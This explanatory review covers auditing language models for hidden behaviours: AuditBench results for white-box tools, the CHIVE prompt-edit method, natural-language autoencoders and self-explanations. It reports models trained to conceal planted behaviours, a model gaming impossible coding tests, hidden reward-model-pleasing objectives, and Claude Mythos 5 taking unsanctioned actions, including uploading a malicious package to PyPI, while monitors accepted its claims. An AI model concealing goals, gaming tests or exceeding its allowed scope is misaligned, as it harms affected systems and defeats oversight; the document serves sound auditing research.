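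The best white-box tools were activation oracles and the steering vector based on confessions. Each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models.

One exception was a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools. This model was also one of the 12 that the researchers had used to tune the tools.

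### How the behaviour was planted

The average effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour planted with | Training not to admit it | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

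The white-box tools' gains and losses almost cancel out. Honesty steering lowered performance by 13 points overall, so the other four must have raised it by about 3 points each on average.

Scaffolded text completion depended even more on how the models were trained. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall figure was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. On the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

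Text completion probably works so well on the document-trained models because they learned from text that explicitly describes the behaviour, and the tool prompts them to write more of it. The 2025 auditing game had the same advantage. Training text seldom describes accidental faults this way, so the benchmark's best result may be the least likely to hold for real faults.

### Good evidence that the agent didn't use

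Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and had a language model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Some of the gap may come from hindsight, because the judge was given the answer and the agent wasn't. The researchers found three other possible reasons in the agents' transcripts.

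Agents often neglected a useful tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Agents with this plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document-trained models. Agents with prefilling often made the model start its reply with words it would probably have said anyway.

Noisy output also misled agents. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with some behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, which agents identified in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it. However, they identified a strong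 concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without it.

Finally, agents saw relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, or none. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model described its rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

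The data scientists who saw a spike at age 38 in their charts and raised no doubts made much the same mistake. In both cases the tool displayed the clue, but the user had to think of a fault that would explain it. Not using the tool is a different problem, which scaffolding can partly solve by running the tool automatically.

### Can an agent stand in for a researcher?

Sheshadri and colleagues say in their announcement that the agent's structure should mirror "how a thoughtful human investigator would operate". They didn't have people audit the same models, so nobody knows how closely human results would match the agent's. A person might explore an unfamiliar tool more persistently than Haiku 4.5 did, or recognise a clue it missed, but would take far longer to read a hundred responses. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to depend less on scaffolding, so a more capable agent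 could also change the ranking of the tools.

People have had trouble with activation oracles too. In the 2026 post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, researchers tested them on reasoning models without planted behaviours. About half of 77 answers were too vague to be useful, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Others were confidently wrong. When a model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that it was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. Correct answers could also be uninformative, because an oracle can often reconstruct the nearby text from the activations, and the researcher could have read that text directly.

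In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) defend the tool against one of the post's findings, that it had almost no ability to detect when a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. They found that some oracles answer "No" to nearly everything. On a similar task, these answers were 50% accurate, but the probabilities behind them gave an AUC of 0.83. They also trained oracles that were less vague and made up fewer details, though they still made up many.

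As a precaution, any user can ask the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept an answer only if it came up at least eight times, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only about a fifth of cases produced one.

Some AuditBench models also had an accidental fault: they finished their answer and then invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this by having a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of the agents' investigations for behaviour that nobody had planted. The fault appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts. It was the only confirmed natural fault in the project, and it was found without any white-box tool. The cause was an error in the data for the stronger training against admissions, in which 11.2% of the examples, on average, had a user's message where the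 model's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

### Later work on planted behaviours

AuditBench's models may be unusually easy to interpret because fine-tuning a model narrowly on one behaviour leaves distinctive traces in its activations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much the training method matters in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They used seven methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. AuditBench does not control for this, so some of its models may be easier to audit simply because they show their behaviour more often.

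Even with this control, the tools' success varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one habit to another. Activation oracles revealed the habit 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had picked it up by training on another model's answers. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers had worked the habit into the model's regular training, which is probably closer to how real faults arise than adding it afterwards. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

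Oracles have a further weakness when no clean version of the model exists. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained one oracle on a model that already preferred Italian food and another on a model fixated on submarines. Each oracle rarely detected its own model's habit but could detect the other model's. The team suggests that an oracle learns to ignore anything present throughout its training. Researchers who fine-tune an open model can avoid this by using an oracle trained on the original, unless the original already had the fault.

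Newer tools score higher on AuditBench. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they have learned. This method outperformed every earlier black-box and white-box tool when used with the same investigator agent. *WaXup* (2026) uses a similar approach, training on 520 models that have their own planted behaviours. A tool trained on planted behaviours may partly learn to recognise traces of the planting, so a high score on other planted behaviours is weak evidence that it can find behaviours that arise naturally.

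White-box tools have so far had much more difficulty with natural behaviours, meaning those that nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that activation oracles and sparse autoencoders did not help an agent predict how changes to a prompt would affect such behaviours. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5, so a weak agent is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

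## CHIVE: do explanations predict behaviour that nobody planted?

When a model makes a mistake that nobody planted, the true cause is usually unknown, so an explanation can't be checked against it. Karvonen and colleagues instead test whether the explanation helps someone predict the effect of changing the prompt, a property known as counterfactual simulatability. Their system for testing this on a large scale is CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

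### Explaining a mistake by editing the prompt

CHIVE has four steps:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, it runs the model another 30 times, and another language model uses the same question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
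4. A language model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE discards the poorly supported ones.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b". Other edits narrowed down the cause:

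| Edit | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Rest of the program removed | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |

Gemma makes the mistake when both names suggest the limits of a range, whatever the rest of the program contains. Each figure comes from 30 answers, so a difference of less than about 20 points could be chance, and the comment may not have helped.

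This is a local explanation, and the agent found it by experiment, without examining the model's internals. Unlike LIME, which deletes words at random, the agent chose edits that could rule out particular hypotheses. Random deletions would not have revealed that "upper" and "lower" cause the same mistake as "max" and "min".

An investigation costs about $1.90 in Claude fees, plus the cost of running the model under study. A researcher can also run one by hand on any model that accepts prompts. The method misses rare faults because of the 30% threshold. It also needs someone to notice that a behaviour is odd, which Karvonen and colleagues found the hardest step to automate. They warn that many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they treat only the measured effects of the edits as facts.

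### Turning activations into sentences

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE to test three white-box tools. Two were activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, which AuditBench had also tested. The third was the natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, which describes an activation vector (the list of activations for one token) in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation vector h and writes a description of it. The second copy reads only the description and calculates an approximation, ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and the score is the fraction of variance explained:

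FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation vector. Suppose there are two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that the average is (0.5, 0.5) and each is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the second copy reconstructs them as (0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7), each squared error is 0.1, and the FVE is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

With an NLA, the user doesn't have to think of a question, which an activation oracle requires, or work from a sparse autoencoder's fixed list of features. This helped researchers investigate a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".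 They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

However, the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while the quality of the writing declined. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they had no such check for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones an auditor most wants.

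Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model with the same hidden objective as in the 2025 auditing game, which was to please reward models. The auditor, an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, could identify the objective with an NLA and ordinary chat, without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But when the agent could search only the training documents about reward models, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of individual bad habits the agent found.

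This result is less general than it looks, for two reasons. The NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a relevant feature. NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which the old scheme undervalued. The change was justified, but it favours tools that supply such evidence.

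### Predicting the effect of an edit

For the CHIVE test, Karvonen and colleagues turned the investigator agent's experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. The false claims are plausible, because the agent chose to test them.

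A second agent, the predictor, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the comparison condition, it had no other information. In the others, it could also call one of the tools up to five times. A call to the oracle returned an answer to one question about a chosen passage. A call to the NLA returned descriptions for up to 32 tokens, and a call to the sparse autoencoder returned active features for up to 32 tokens.

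The table shows the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with predictors from three companies:

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved performance, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools didn't help Opus on a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues tried allowing two or ten calls instead of five, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving each tool's prompts and settings, but neither change helped. They had removed vague or unreliable claims beforehand, but restoring them didn't change the conclusion.

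The researchers are unlikely to be biased against the tools, because Karvonen led the work on activation oracles and the other three authors helped to develop NLAs.

### Why the tools didn't help

The tools changed the predictor's verdict on 8–16% of claims, mostly towards "the edit won't matter". With the NLA, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, so its overall accuracy fell by about two points.

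In one case where the NLA's descriptions helped, the prompt asked for a small model to power a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so the predictor lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25. This made the prediction more accurate, because Gemma kept recommending models that can't generate text.

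In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would make a difference from 0.56 to 0.32, and predicted that it wouldn't. But changing the default stopped Gemma from looking up xqc.

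Karvonen and colleagues think the tools fail because they describe what is present but almost never what causes what. They had a language model check the NLA's output for each of 479 true claims, and it found an explicit statement that the edited factor caused the behaviour for only three (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the conversation. This analysis covered only the NLA, so the other two tools may have failed for different reasons.

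The same diagnosis could explain why such tools did better on planted behaviours. A model trained to hide a secret word may have that word in its activations when nothing in the prompt suggests it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. In the randomNum case, the prompt contained the cause along with many other possible causes, and the predictor needed to know which of them mattered.

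### What the test leaves out

The tools in the test could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering because a predictor that can change the model's internals could nearly run the experiment it is meant to predict. That is sensible for a prediction test, but it excludes the white-box methods that test causes directly. Attribution graphs, which propose causes, weren't included either. The result is therefore evidence against three ways of reading activations, not against white-box methods in general. Karvonen and colleagues also don't know how well a perfect tool would do, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

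Prediction is also only a proxy for what researchers want from these tools, as the paper acknowledges. Anyone who can run a white-box tool on Gemma can rename the parameters and see what happens. The tools would be more valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such suspicions in Opus 4.6. The NLA's descriptions referred to a test in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% for ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model itself never mentioned a test. The rates moved as expected when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, but nobody can observe what the model believed.

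Karvonen and colleagues argue that if a tool fails where people can check its answers, they have less reason to trust it where they can't. This argument is fair for questions about causes but weaker for questions about whether a concept is present at all. An auditor looking for unspoken suspicions needs to know whether a concept is present, and CHIVE doesn't measure that.

The claim tells the predictor what the odd behaviour is, so the test also can't show whether a tool would help a researcher notice that behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs mainly to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then confirm by other methods. Karvonen and colleagues tested how much the NLA was needed to generate hypotheses in four of its published case studies, including the Russian answers. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes.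 In every case, the cause that the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

This suggests that a researcher should ask a language model for hypotheses before using a white-box tool. But there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have influenced what they mentioned.

### Asking the model to explain itself

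Users can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such explanations help with the same predictions. Five other models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged claims about two Qwen models with and without the Qwen model's own explanation. The explanations did not improve the judgements.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) had reached a more favourable conclusion, that models' explanations do help to predict their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference. Mayne and colleagues asked models to explain how they classified rows of a table, while CHIVE collects mistakes and oddities from open-ended conversations. A researcher looking for faults is more likely to be dealing with the kind of behaviour CHIVE collects.

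The reasoning that some models write before they answer can mislead too. When asked to write a story about two television shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. Its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a hit, but when the agent moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained the Qwen models on tens of thousands of CHIVE's results. In one version, the models learned to write explanations like the investigator agent's. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. In the other version, the models learned only to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. This worked much better. On new CHIVE claims, the trained models predicted their own behaviour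 about as well as Opus 4.8 did.

The yes-or-no training also carried over to a task that was not part of it. Some prompts contained a hint, either the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute or a suggested answer to an exam question. The models had to say whether they would have answered differently without the hint. A good predictor says yes often when the hint mattered and rarely when it didn't:

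| Predictor | Yes, opinion mattered | Yes, opinion didn't matter | Yes, exam hint mattered | Yes, exam hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |

Before training, the smaller model always answered yes. After training, it was right most of the time about opinions, but it still attributed its answers to exam hints far too often. The larger model rarely attributed an answer to a hint wrongly, but even after training it missed most of the cases where a hint had changed its answer.

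The models may have learned to make these predictions without looking inside themselves. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on results about a Llama model, and the Llama model on results about Qwen3-8B. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the training seems to teach facts about how a model behaves, which any model can learn. An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that the same two models had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour on prompts with hints. That advantage may be fragile, or it may need more data to appear on varied tasks.

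### Investigating real incidents

In December 2026, Lindsey said that investigations of harmful behaviour by Claude models were one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or what in its context drove a decision, which Lindsey calls natural questions for interpretability. One of Lindsey's two examples is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), about tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

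The other covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic concluded from such statements that the models believed this, but it later said it should not have made so strong a claim from their writing alone.

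The later investigation combined several methods, and much of its evidence came from editing the transcript and rerunning the model, as CHIVE does. At one point before the upload, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said so from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A line stating outright that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders of which systems were in scope worked 90% of the time when they came last in the transcript, but only 40% when they came three turns earlier.

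The investigators also used NLAs and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation vector resembles the average one just before a given word. According to Anthropic, this evidence weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. The investigators most trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But written reasoning had misled Anthropic in July. It would also have misled some of the company's newer automated monitors, which accepted Mythos 5's claim that the environment was simulated.

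Anthropic's summary of the investigation includes no comparison with investigators who lacked the interpretability tools, so it doesn't measure how much the tools helped. Researchers could give two teams the same transcripts and only one team the tools. Nobody could grade the teams' conclusions about what the model believed, but researchers could grade their answers to a narrower question, such as which edits would have made the model stop.
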